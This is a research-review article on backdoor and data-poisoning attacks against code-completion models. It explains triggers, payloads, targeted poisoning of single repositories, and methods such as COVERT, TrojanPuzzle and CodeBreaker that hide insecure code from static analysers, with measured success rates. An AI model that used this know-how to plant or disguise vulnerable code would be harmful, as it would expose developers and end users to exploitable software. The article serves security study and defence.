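# Backdoors in code-generation and code-completion models

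## How code models are trained and what a backdoor in one is

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to complete, write, search or summarise programs. Such models run GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor, and coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. A backdoor in a code model is a behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue. Without the cue, the model behaves normally. In much of the research, the planted behaviour is suggesting insecure code. The programmer accepts a suggestion that looks ordinary, the program ships, and the attacker later exploits the vulnerability. Research on backdoors in code models goes back to *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), in which Schuster, Song and colleagues described an attack on code autocompleters.

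### From public repositories to a code model

In both autocompleters and coding agents, a model reads a sequence of tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a line, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Schuster and colleagues examined one file in which the programmer had to choose a mode for the AES cipher. Before any attack, their completer gave CBC, which the programmer had used, a probability of 91.7%, and gave 3.8% to ECB, an old mode that leaks patterns in the encrypted data. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting what programmers wrote, not directly for writing safe code, so the ranking roughly reflects what people in the training files chose in similar contexts. Someone who can add to those files, or train the model further, can change the ranking.

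Code models are trained in stages, most of which are documented in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The first stage, pretraining, uses enormous amounts of general text and code. A second round, now often called mid-training, moves the model towards programming. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, it used trillions of tokens, including GitHub code in 370 programming languages, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar stage for Copilot's completion model, which used nearly 10 million public and internal repositories. Attack papers often call this kind of training fine-tuning, which can mislead. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), for example, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues fine-tune a model by continuing its training on 80,000 Python files,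 nearly all taken directly from GitHub.

Supervised fine-tuning in the narrower sense uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples of the desired behavior. Instruction tuning is the variant where each example pairs a request in plain language with a response. The Qwen team used in-house data, recorded agent sessions that had passed an execution check, and questions and answers based on documentation. Microsoft fine-tuned its newest inline model for Copilot on recorded editing sessions, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026).

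The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. Qwen's reward comes largely from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. The Qwen team made about 800,000 practice tasks by inserting bugs into existing projects and keeping those that the projects' own tests caught. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training inside real, runnable repositories. Microsoft instead has another language model grade each proposed edit as good or bad. Unit tests catch code that fails, but insecure code usually works, so test-based rewards do not by themselves select against it. The Qwen team did add some tasks whose checks cover security.

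The training data for the early stages comes mostly from strangers, since anyone can publish a repository or open a pull request. Later data comes from company staff, other models and, more recently, users. An older and larger Qwen model, for example, rewrote the web pages and produced the agent sessions. Copilot's first models were trained on public data and hand-crafted samples, and GitHub then added the interactions of Microsoft employees. From 24 April 2026, under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub also trains on what users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans type and accept, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt.

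### A backdoor by example

Flask is a Python library for building websites. Its `render_template` function is the safe way to fill in a page, because by default it neutralises any HTML that another visitor has typed in. Calling Jinja2, the template engine underneath Flask, directly skips that step, so one visitor can plant a script in a page that others will open. Aghakhani and colleagues used these two calls in one of their experiments. Given a file that imports Flask and contains a half-finished function for serving a page, a clean model typically suggests `render_template`. The attacker wants the model to suggest the direct Jinja2 call instead.

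The Flask import and the half-finished function are the trigger, which activates the planted behaviour. The unsafe call is the payload, the code the attacker wants the model to produce. Schuster and colleagues call it the bait. The attacker publishes files in which the payload follows the trigger, and a model trained on them learns the association as it would any other pattern in code. In this attack, called data poisoning, the attacker supplies examples and someone else trains the model. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker crafted. Aghakhani and colleagues put 160 crafted files into a set of 80,000, a poison rate of 0.2%.

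In model poisoning, the attacker alters or further trains the model itself and then gets people to use it, for instance by uploading it to a public hub. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), by Fendley, Staley and colleagues, classifies an attack as data poisoning if the attacker changes only the data, and as model poisoning if the attacker controls the training procedure, even if crafted data is part of the attack. Controlling the procedure allows a higher poison rate. An outsider can poison only a small fraction of the corpus, whereas Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, who train the model themselves in *Poison with Style* (2026), could make half of their final training set malicious.

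*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) divides a backdoor attack into two phases. The attacker first poisons the model's training, and the damage comes later, when the model is used. An attacker can trigger a backdoor in an image classifier by putting the right sticker on a road sign. But attackers cannot normally type in a victim's file, so the trigger for a code-completion model has to be something the victim will write anyway.

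Triggers range from very broad to very narrow, and the narrow ones are harder to find by accident. A broad trigger can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary context. If the payload appears in every Flask page, for example, it is unclear whether the model has a backdoor or is just a bad model. Tran and colleagues criticize the backdoor of Schuster and colleagues for lacking stealth because it fired whenever an encryption interface was in use. That criticism is fair to the broad version of the attack, but Schuster and colleagues also built a targeted version, meant to fire only in files from a single repository or developer. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) defines a backdoor as a hidden behaviour that activates only in the presence of a trigger, which covers both versions.

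### Measuring one

To count successes, researchers have to tell unsafe code from safe code. Many use static analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep, which check code for known flaws without running it. Researchers identify the flaws by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weakness types. The Flask flaw above is CWE-79, cross-site scripting.

The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs for which the model produces the payload. If *n* prompts contain the trigger and *v* of the completions are vulnerable, the rate is 100 × *v* / *n*. False activation occurs when the model produces the payload without the trigger. Both rates are hard to interpret without the same measurements on the original model, and Tran and colleagues report all four measurements. Their trigger is the layout that a popular Python formatting tool gives to code.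 Their figures are the percentage of completions in which CodeQL found the flaw.

| Flaw and test prompts | Poisoned, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Original, trigger | Original, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20), synthetic scripts | 94.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Input validation, relevant real scripts | 90.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Input validation, random real scripts | 46.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
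| Path traversal (CWE-22), synthetic scripts | 87.6 | 12.8 | 15.7 | 29.3 |

The first three rows use the same flaw and trigger, but their success rates range from 47% to 95%. Random scripts presumably often have no natural place for an input-validation flaw. The paper's headline figure of 95% comes from the synthetic prompts, which resemble the ones used in training, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test prompts.

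False activation rates also need to be compared with the original model's rate. On relevant real scripts, the poisoned model wrote the flaw 5.8% of the time without the trigger, but the original did so 3.4% of the time, which leaves 2.4 points attributable to the poisoning. In the last row, the poisoned model wrote path-traversal flaws less often without the trigger than the original did (12.8% against 29.3%), probably because the attackers also trained it to give secure answers to untriggered prompts. A buyer who scanned both models' output for this flaw without using the trigger would therefore choose the poisoned model.

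Code models can offer several suggestions for the same prompt, and attack@k takes account of that. It is the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of *k* sampled suggestions contains the payload. Aghakhani and colleagues held back 40 files per flaw, cut each one off just before the security-relevant call, sampled 50 suggestions and looked at the first *k*. For path traversal (a visitor getting at files outside the intended folder) the arithmetic went like this:

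- Before poisoning, the first suggestion contained the flaw on 1 prompt of 40, which is 2.5% at *k* = 1.
- At least one of the first ten suggestions contained it on 5 prompts, which is 12.5% at *k* = 10.
- After two passes over data poisoned in the plainest way, with the unsafe call in ordinary code, the figure at *k* = 10 was 29 prompts, or 72.5%.

Attack@k can only rise with *k*, and how fast it rises shows how evenly the hits are spread. If every suggestion had the same independent chance *p* of containing the payload, attack@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Averaged over four flaws, the plain attack scored 41.88% at *k* = 10, which would imply a *p* of about 5% and an attack@50 of about 93%. The measured attack@50 was 56.88%, so the payload appears easily for some prompts and flaws and hardly at all for others. For a programmer who sees one suggestion at a time, attack@1 is the closest measure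 of real exposure. A high attack@50 mainly shows that the model can produce the payload.

The remaining measure is how well the model performs on clean tasks. For models that write whole functions, the usual metric is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single attempt passes the tests, on sets such as HumanEval (164 hand-written Python problems) and MBPP. Schuster and colleagues used a simpler metric, how often the programmer's actual choice was among the top five suggestions. In their case studies of targeted attacks, it fell from 92.6% to between 91.1% and 91.6%. Tran and colleagues' models had larger drops. They put the loss below 5% in their abstract, but their model with the input-validation backdoor fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP, and the one with a SQL-injection backdoor fell to 73.8% on HumanEval.

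An attacker wants a backdoor to reduce the model's ordinary performance as little as possible, because programmers drop an assistant that writes broken code, and a backdoor in a model nobody uses does nothing. An attacker who poisons training data must also get past the developer's tests before release. Microsoft's team saves a version of its inline model every 100 training steps and screens each on 19 hand-picked cases. Versions that pass go through larger benchmarks, internal use and live experiments, and a statistically significant drop in any of the designated quality measures blocks release. Poison that reduced ordinary performance could easily get that version of the model rejected. But these tests measure usefulness, so a backdoor that doesn't reduce usefulness can pass them. A poisoned model on a public hub may face no such screening, which is perhaps why its makers can tolerate a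 bigger loss in performance.

### Accidental flaws and attacks through the prompt

The clean model wrote a path-traversal flaw on 5 of 40 prompts despite having no known backdoor, because programmers make that mistake in public code and models reproduce it. A single vulnerable suggestion is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. The table does show evidence of one, because the trigger sharply raises the poisoned model's flaw rate but not the original model's. Someone with neither the original model nor a guess at the trigger cannot make this comparison.

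Attacks through the prompt are easier to confuse with backdoors, because they also use a cue in the input to bring out bad code. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) presents INSEC, an attack that leaves the model unchanged. The attacker searches by trial and error for a short comment that pushes the model towards a given flaw, then gets the victim to install an editor plug-in that inserts the comment into every request, just above the line to be completed, without the programmer seeing it. Across 16 CWEs and five programming languages, the attack raised the share of insecure completions by around 50 percentage points, with little loss of working code on most of the models. Developing it against one commercial OpenAI model cost less than $10. The researchers also built a working plug-in for GitHub Copilot but did not release it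 to real users.

Testing the cue on an untouched model distinguishes an INSEC attack from a backdoor. The INSEC comment still works, because it exploits what the model already does, but a backdoor's trigger has no effect, because only the poisoned model has learned the association. Removing the plug-in ends an INSEC attack, whereas a backdoor is stored in the model's weights and is present in every copy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, accordingly lists backdoor poisoning and prompt injection as separate classes of attack.

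An attacker could combine a backdoor with control of the prompt, using the prompt to insert the trigger. Tran and colleagues object that many earlier poisoning attacks implicitly assume this control, which they consider unrealistic for code completion. The assumption also looks odd in light of INSEC, because an attacker who can already write into the prompt may not need a backdoor.

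## Poisoning an autocompleter against one repository or developer

Many projects repeat the same lines at the top of their files, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or an import of the project's own core module. Schuster and colleagues (USENIX Security, August 2021) used such lines to target a single project with a backdoor. Other backdoor research on code models at the time assumed that the attacker could edit the code under analysis, for example to get malware past a classifier. In this attack, the attacker gets insecure code into other people's programs without editing their files.

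Poisoning aimed at particular users closely resembles the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), which poisons training data so that a model misclassifies one naturally occurring part of its inputs. Neither attack requires tampering at the time of use. The researchers believed that targeting particular users was entirely new, but the newer element was identifying programmers by a line of text and giving them an answer the attacker chose.

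### Two completers and three insecure choices

Schuster and colleagues themselves trained the two models they attacked, Pythia and GPT-2, on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub. Pythia, a design that Microsoft had used in Visual Studio IntelliCode, takes a program as a syntax tree without comments. It predicts only attributes, the names after the dot in expressions such as `os.listdir`. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model with a little over 100 million parameters, takes code as plain text, including comments, and can predict any token. Deep TabNine, a commercial code completer at the time, also used the GPT-2 architecture. Each model took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card.

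They taught the completers three insecure choices:

- **ECB mode for encryption.** ECB leaks patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically.
- **SSLv3 for network connections.** This obsolete protocol lets someone in the middle of a connection steal login details. Python's naming makes the mistake easy, because `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the common and safe option, looks almost the same as `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` but actually excludes SSLv3.
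- **Too few iterations in password-based encryption.** Software repeats a hash many times when it turns a password into a key, so that guessing passwords is slow. The researchers took 1,000 iterations as the recommended minimum. Pythia cannot learn this one, since the iteration count is a number and not an attribute.

Programmers already make all three mistakes without help, which is why a suggestion to make them does not look strange.

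### How the poison singles out one project

The attacker first needs a feature that appears in the target's files and hardly any others. Schuster and colleagues collected candidates from the top 15% of each target file, either names the programmers had chosen or passages of up to five lines. They searched only near the top because these completers use no code below the cursor. They discarded every candidate that also appeared in a random sample of other people's files, and kept the few that together covered the most files in the target. For vj4, a platform for programming contests, two module names covered 77% of the files. For Sugar Tensor, a machine-learning library, one line naming the author covered 92%. The features appeared in none of 1,000 files drawn from other repositories.

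Many projects are harder to identify from a few features. Three features covered at least half the files in only 50% of the roughly 200 test repositories with more than ten files, or 60% if comments counted. The attack experiments used only repositories where at most three features covered at least 75% of the files, so their results are for projects that suit the attack.

The two main kinds of crafted training file are bad examples, which contain the target's feature and complete a security-relevant call with an insecure option such as ECB, and good examples, which lack the feature and complete the same kind of call with a secure option such as CBC.

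Without the good examples, the attack would probably affect everyone. If every crafted encryption call ended in ECB, the easiest thing for the model to learn would be to complete all encryption calls with ECB, regardless of the feature. The good examples contradict that pattern. The researchers also built both kinds of example from the same files, so the feature was the main remaining predictor of how a call ended. A third set of files used other attributes of the same module, to keep the completer from suggesting an encryption mode every time the programmer mentioned the encryption library.

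As a side effect, the good examples further train the model to suggest secure options to everyone outside the target. Under model poisoning, GPT-2 became less likely to suggest the insecure option to those people than it had been before the attack.

### The basicRAT case

basicRAT is a small program for controlling another computer remotely, written for research. The feature that marked its files was an accident of formatting: a standard line declaring the text encoding, then a gap, then an empty comment. About 10% of the training files had the encoding line, but only about 0.1% of randomly sampled files had the whole pattern. Since about 2% of repositories choose an AES mode anywhere, the researchers estimated that the backdoor would find 0.001 × 0.02, or two files, per 100,000 other repositories. The multiplication assumes that the two things are unrelated, which seems reasonable for a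 quirk of layout.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the crafted files. At the line where basicRAT's programmer had chosen CBC, the suggestions changed as follows:

| Suggestion | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CBC | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| ECB | 3.8% | 100.0% |
| CTR | 2.6% | 0.0% |

(A summary table in the same paper gives ECB's starting figure as 2.4%, but the difference doesn't affect the result.) The percentages are shares among the attributes of the AES module, because the simulated editor discarded all other completions and rescaled the rest. A figure of 100% may not alarm a programmer, since clean completers are nearly as certain that `np` follows `import numpy as`. The first choice in a file matters more than later ones because the completer tends to repeat the programmer's earlier choices. Someone who accepts ECB in the encryption function is likely to be offered it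 again in the decryption function.

Poisoning had a similar effect in two other cases. In a tool for downloading music from NetEase, where every file opens with a comment containing the project's name, the completer's confidence in ECB rose from 3.8% to 100%. In Remi, a library for building web interfaces, its confidence in SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2%. Before poisoning, the top suggestion at that line in Remi was not a protocol version and had a confidence of only 35.9%.

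The case studies give little evidence of how the attacks affect non-target files, because the researchers had only four such files for each kind of choice. In those files, the model's average confidence in ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7% under the basicRAT attack. The attack made flawed code worse, since basicRAT and the NetEase music tool already misused cryptography, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out. The music tool, for instance, hard-coded a value where encryption needs a fresh random one.

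### Altering the model or only its training data

In all three cases the attacker fine-tuned the model directly, which requires control of some part of the supply chain, such as the editor plug-in that contains the model or the server that trains it. Data poisoning requires only a repository in the training set, and Schuster and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy the GitHub stars needed to get one selected.

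For a larger comparison, they inserted security-relevant calls at random places in real files and counted how often the insecure option was the top suggestion. The pre-attack equivalent of every figure below was under 4%.

| Completer and insecure option | Model poisoning, target | Model poisoning, elsewhere | Data poisoning, target | Data poisoning, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
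| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, too few iterations | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 27.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 58.2% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

Model poisoning affected its target and had almost no effect elsewhere, but data poisoning of GPT-2 also changed suggestions outside the target. Before the attack, GPT-2 never ranked ECB as its top suggestion. Afterward, it did so 49.5% of the time in the target and 22% of the time in unrelated files. Across the three insecure options, GPT-2 put the bad choice first only about 1.5 to 2.3 times as often inside the target as outside. The paper's abstract describes a poisoned completer as "much more likely" to suggest the insecure option to the target, which fits the model poisoning results but overstates the difference for GPT-2 under data poisoning.

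Pythia's results are harder to interpret. Data poisoning failed completely to make ECB its top suggestion, yet worked better than model poisoning for SSLv3. Each targeted data-poisoning figure is based on only three repositories, compared with ten for model poisoning, so one unusual project could change it substantially. Looking only at the top suggestion also understates the attack's effect on non-target files for developers who read the whole list. In those files, the share of Pythia's top-five lists that included SSLv3 rose from 0% to 73.4% under data poisoning and from 0.1% to 47.3% under model poisoning.

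The attack probably leaks in GPT-2 because the model gets so little training in telling the two kinds of example apart. In model poisoning, the attacker trains on the crafted files five times, and only on the prediction that matters. In data poisoning, GPT-2 trains on the entire corpus once, and the crafted calls are a tiny part of its predictions. The attack leaked even though the researchers had already raised the number of files of each kind from 800 to 3,000 and repeated the target's feature within each bad example. Pythia trained on its corpus 30 times and separated target from non-target much better on SSLv3, which fits this explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

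When a targeted attack leaks into other projects, it reaches more victims but is also easier to detect. Someone who tests the completer on a few unrelated projects could well notice that it now recommends ECB in a fifth of them. The same test would find nothing wrong with the model-poisoned GPT-2, which looks slightly safer than the original.

### What the attack costs in accuracy

The attacks barely changed ordinary accuracy. Under model poisoning, top-five accuracy fell from 92.7% to about 92% for GPT-2 and from 88.5% to around 88% for Pythia. The targeted ECB attacks caused the largest drops, of 1.6 and 2 percentage points. Data poisoning caused no measurable loss, and the poisoned GPT-2 models scored between 92.6% and 92.9%.

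These averages cover all kinds of attributes, and accuracy sometimes fell much more for attributes close to the trigger. After the targeted ECB attack by data poisoning, GPT-2's top suggestion for *other* attributes of the encryption module was right 0% of the time, down from 21%. The researchers had left out the third set of files, which was meant to prevent this, from GPT-2's targeted data poisoning. A developer who tested the completer on cryptographic code might therefore notice a problem that would barely change the average on a general benchmark.

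### Does targeting work on newer models?

Completers of 2020 chose one name from a short list, but current models write whole functions, so the insecure call has to appear within a longer piece of free text. Aghakhani and colleagues tested targeting in that setting with CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce. They added Sugar Tensor's author line to their crafted files for the path-traversal flaw and kept the original secure files, without the line, as good examples. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the simplest version of the attack produced the flaw at least once on 75% of prompts after three passes over the data. The same attack had reached 80% when it wasn't aimed at a particular developer, so targeting one reduced its success only slightly.

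However, the researchers reported no rate for prompts without the author line, which is where the leak in GPT-2 occurred. That experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to write the flaw for one developer or for everybody.

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) ran a better test in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, using the same prompts with and without the trigger. They targeted a group of developers whose files carry a particular licence line, found in 0.13% of the training files. They poisoned 2% of the training data, which is a large share for an outsider to poison. The figures are the share of all completions that contained the insecure call.

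| CodeGen model | ECB, no licence line | ECB, licence line | Path traversal, no licence line | Path traversal, licence line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 5% | 57% | 7% | 64% |
| 2 billion | 9% | 69% | 7% | 77% |
| 6 billion | 12% | 13% | 6% | 73% |

So targeting still works in free text. For path traversal, the leak beyond the target was also small, since a 350-million-parameter model trained on clean data already wrote the insecure call in 5% of completions. The ECB attack failed on the largest model, but I hesitate to attribute this to the model's size.

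Path traversal worked on that model. Rubel and colleagues also used measurements from the smallest model to disguise the insecure call in their training files, and the disguise may have transferred poorly.

Their results on the share of data poisoned help to explain the leak in GPT-2. Another version of the attack used the text of the Apache licence as the trigger and path traversal as the flaw. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the 350-million-parameter model wrote the flaw in 12% of completions without the licence and 13% with it. Both figures were above the clean model's 3% to 5%, so the model had learned to write the flaw more often but not to tie it to the licence. With 1% poisoned, the figures were 7% without the licence and 64% with it. A small amount of poisoned data can therefore slightly raise the rate of the flaw for all users, and concentrating it on the target takes more. A distinctive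 trigger probably helps too. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), a plainly poisoned model produced insecure code without the trigger on 13 of 40 test files when the trigger was an ordinary Flask import, and on 3 of 40 when it was an unusual comment.

Another weakness of the 2021 experiments is that Schuster and colleagues took the identifying features from the same files they used to test the attack. A real attacker has only older files, because the code to be completed does not exist yet. The researchers answer that a feature found in dozens of a project's files will very likely appear in the next one. They also confirmed by hand that the backdoor fired in newly added files when the feature was a name. Their argument is plausible for a licence notice or a core import, but less so for a quirk like basicRAT's empty comment, which could disappear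 when someone changes editor. The later experiments do not settle the question, because both teams inserted the trigger into the test prompts themselves. A direct test would take features from one year's files and try the attack on the next year's.

The feature must also be within the model's context when the programmer reaches the vulnerable call. CodeGen reads at most 2,048 tokens, so the licence at the top of a long file can fall outside that limit. Rubel and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the trigger within 150 lines of the call, which they admit is not always realistic. Newer models with longer contexts don't have this limitation, so they are easier to target in this respect.

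### Other ways to pick a victim

Schuster and colleagues needed the target's files to find an identifying feature. Rubel and colleagues point out that an attacker without access to private code can often guess one, such as the company's name. Targeting an organisation may be easier than targeting a single project, because a name in a copyright notice can identify all of the organisation's code.

Tran and colleagues use a developer's formatting style as the trigger, which an attacker could also infer from public repositories. Their models have 14 to 70 billion parameters, so much larger models can learn a conditional flaw, at least when the attacker controls the training. Formatting is a crude way to single someone out because popular formatters have millions of users.

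The cue that identifies a target can come from the hardware running the model instead of the file being edited. Chips differ in how they order and round additions, so the same model produces slightly different internal values on different hardware. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a model to amplify those differences and write vulnerable code on one chosen platform. Given identical prompts, the model was three times more likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform. The attack affects anyone who runs the model on that platform, and an auditor who tests it on different hardware can miss the effect.

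Users of chat models and coding agents may also name the customer in the request. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, a case study from the security vendor Hirundo, Luria (2026) reports that the security of a released model's code varied with the organisation named in the prompt. However, such a difference can arise without anyone planting it.

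## Hiding insecure code from scanners of the training data

Poisoned files have to get past any cleaning a developer does before training. Those that Schuster and colleagues crafted contain the insecure call as ordinary working code, so a developer can find and remove them with a static analysis tool. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this for the Flask flaw. Semgrep's public rules already included one for calling Jinja2 directly, and it flagged every file that the plain attack had poisoned.

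False positives do little harm in this kind of filtering, because the developer can usually replace a few thousand harmless files that the tool discards. An attacker therefore needs poison that the tool does not detect at all, and the same researchers built two attacks, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, to produce it.

### Poison in the comments

Static analysis tools check code that will run, so they generally skip comments and docstrings, the blocks of text in which Python programmers describe what a function does. A language model trains on this text just as it trains on code. COVERT exploits this difference by putting the poisoned code in a docstring. The docstring has to contain the whole file, because a model trained on only the insecure call there would learn to write the call only in docstrings.

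COVERT hides the call from an analyser but not from a text search. A developer who knows which call to look for can search every file, including comments, and delete any matches.

TrojanPuzzle gets around the text search by never writing out the whole insecure call. In the Flask example, it leaves out the word `render`. The researchers made 16 copies of each poisoned file and replaced the word with random text, both in the call and in the line that imports Flask's page-rendering function. In every copy, the random text in the import line appears again in the call, so the model learns to copy it from the import line into the call. A real Flask file has `render` in its import line, so the poisoned model copies that word and writes a complete insecure call that appeared in none of the poisoned files.

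The attack works only if the victim's file contains the missing part. About 98% of the relevant Flask files did, but only 37% of those for SQL injection did. The conference's reviewers objected that the attack does not work for arbitrary flaws and asked for an example with improper input validation (CWE-20). The researchers conceded the objection, but said they could not provide the example because they had found no real code in which that flaw could arise and did not want to use invented code.

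### What hiding costs the attacker

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model for up to three passes on the 80,000 files described earlier, of which 160 were poisoned and made from only ten source files. They tested four flaws: cross-site scripting, path traversal, unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) and SQL injection (CWE-89). They then repeated the experiment with twice as much clean data, and with a larger model. The figures are attack@10, averaged over the flaws and the three passes.

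| Attack | 350M model, 80,000 files | 350M model, 160,000 files | 2.7B model, 80,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 20.00% | 18.54% |

With 40 prompts per flaw, each average covers 480 tests. The plain attack succeeded in 201 of them, COVERT in 198 and TrojanPuzzle in 98. Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the success rate, while leaving out a word roughly halved it. TrojanPuzzle's 20% was still well above the untouched model's 3.75% on the same prompts. The attack rates are all slightly overstated, because the researchers sampled at three levels of randomness and reported the highest rate.

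Doubling the clean data halved the poison rate but barely affected TrojanPuzzle. For path traversal, training on up to 240,000 files also made no significant difference. The number of poisoned files seems to matter more than their share, at least over this range, so a developer cannot count on a large training set to weaken the attack.

Training beyond two passes weakened the attacks. TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 18% of prompts after one pass, about 26% after two and 17% after three. For path traversal, the researchers continued to ten passes. Between the second and the tenth, the plain attack's success rate fell from 72.5% to 45%, COVERT's from 77.5% to 50% and TrojanPuzzle's from 52.5% to 17.5%. This surprised the researchers, since image classifiers tend to fit poisoned data more closely the longer they train. The model may have begun to memorise the ten source files instead of learning a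 pattern that carries over to new ones.

The attacks also worked better when the flaw was already common in the collected code. The unsafe Jinja2 call appeared only seven times in the researchers' 18,310 repositories, and all three attacks did poorly on it. They did best on path traversal and unsafe loading, where the insecure calls appeared 504 and 87 times. The researchers suggest that poisoning is easier when the model's training data already contains the mistake.

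The attacks' reliance on copied files is a weakness that these tests did not examine. The researchers removed duplicates from their GitHub data before adding the poison. A developer who removed duplicates after the poison was added would have cut the plain and COVERT poison from 160 files to ten. An attacker could avoid this by starting from more source files, but TrojanPuzzle needs its near-identical copies to teach the model the substitution. The researchers argue that random comment lines would make the copies different enough to survive deduplication. That is plausible against a crude filter, but they don't show that the attack still works with those lines added.

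### CodeBreaker's two objections

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (USENIX Security 2024) raises two objections to hiding poison in comments. A developer can strip comments before training, which removes both the COVERT and TrojanPuzzle poison. And once the poisoned model is in use, it suggests the insecure call as plain code, which a scanner on the programmer's side can flag.

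Stripping comments could make the model worse. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that earlier work found comments important for training code models, likely because programmers often ask for code by describing it in a comment. A developer could instead extract code from docstrings and scan it like any other code. That would expose COVERT but not TrojanPuzzle, whose poisoned files don't contain the actual insecure call.

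Scanners don't reliably catch plain insecure code, although the objection about output assumes they do. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), three static analysers missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of 44 samples of undisguised generated code. Tran and colleagues ran Meta's CodeShield scanner on vulnerable code from their poisoned models. It caught 75% of the command-injection flaws (CWE-78) but none of the input-validation, path-traversal or cross-site scripting flaws. A programmer who scanned every suggestion would still have accepted many of the insecure ones.

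CodeBreaker, the attack introduced in the 2024 paper, disguises the insecure code itself so that scanners flag neither the training files nor the model's suggestions. GPT-4 rewrites the code without changing what it does, and the attacker keeps the versions that the scanners miss. The researchers used three analysers (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) to select versions, and held back CodeQL and SonarCloud to test whether the disguise also worked on tools not used to create it. They added a further round of rewriting to evade GPT-4 acting as a security reviewer, because code that evaded the analysers did not necessarily evade a language model.

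GPT-4 was much better at hiding the flaws than 20 established code transformations. For two of the three flaws tested, those transformations produced no version that all five analysers missed.

### Does the disguise weaken the backdoor?

Disguised code is longer and stranger than the original, so it might be harder for a model to learn. The researchers tested this on the same CodeGen model, again with 160 crafted files among 80,000. They sampled ten suggestions for each of 40 prompts, 400 in all. The table gives the results for the Flask flaw, with a comment as the trigger.

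| Attack | Prompts with an insecure suggestion, after one pass | After three passes | Insecure suggestions, after one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22 | 21 | 154 | 154 |
| COVERT | 9 | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 8 | 13 | 14 | 45 |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from analysers | 25 | 18 | 178 | 123 |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from GPT-4 | 23 | 19 | 185 | 141 |

After one pass of training, the disguised code appeared slightly more often than the plain code. With further training it became less frequent relative to the plain code, but it still appeared far more often than the code from the two attacks that use docstrings. The researchers also checked the generated code by hand and found that 97% to 98% of the disguised payloads in these two versions still worked.

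COVERT does much worse in the CodeBreaker experiments than in the TrojanPuzzle paper that introduced it, where it matched the plain attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to COVERT because the CodeBreaker experiments followed an early version of that paper, which used an explicit trigger, whereas the later version uses the surrounding code. In a rerun with the newer set-up, the CodeBreaker versions produced the flaw in at least one of 50 suggestions on 38% to 41% of prompts.

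*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a separate replication, reports success rates for the Flask flaw of 52% for the plain attack, 35% for COVERT and 17% for TrojanPuzzle. The two CodeBreaker versions in the table reached 72% and 65%. For two other flaws, disabled certificate checks and servers open to every network, the plain attack did better than CodeBreaker, at 85% to 89%. TrojanPuzzle never exceeded 23%. It is thus fairly well established that leaving out a word lowers the success rate, but whether the CodeBreaker disguise helps or hurts seems to depend on the flaw.

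These experiments all used models from the small CodeGen family and a few dozen prompts per flaw. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) repeated the four attacks on newer models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. These models also learned the payloads, but 1% to 5% of their training data was poisoned, at least five times the share in the earlier work. Nobody has shown that a current commercial model would learn the payloads from 160 disguised files.

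### How well the disguise fooled scanners in 2024

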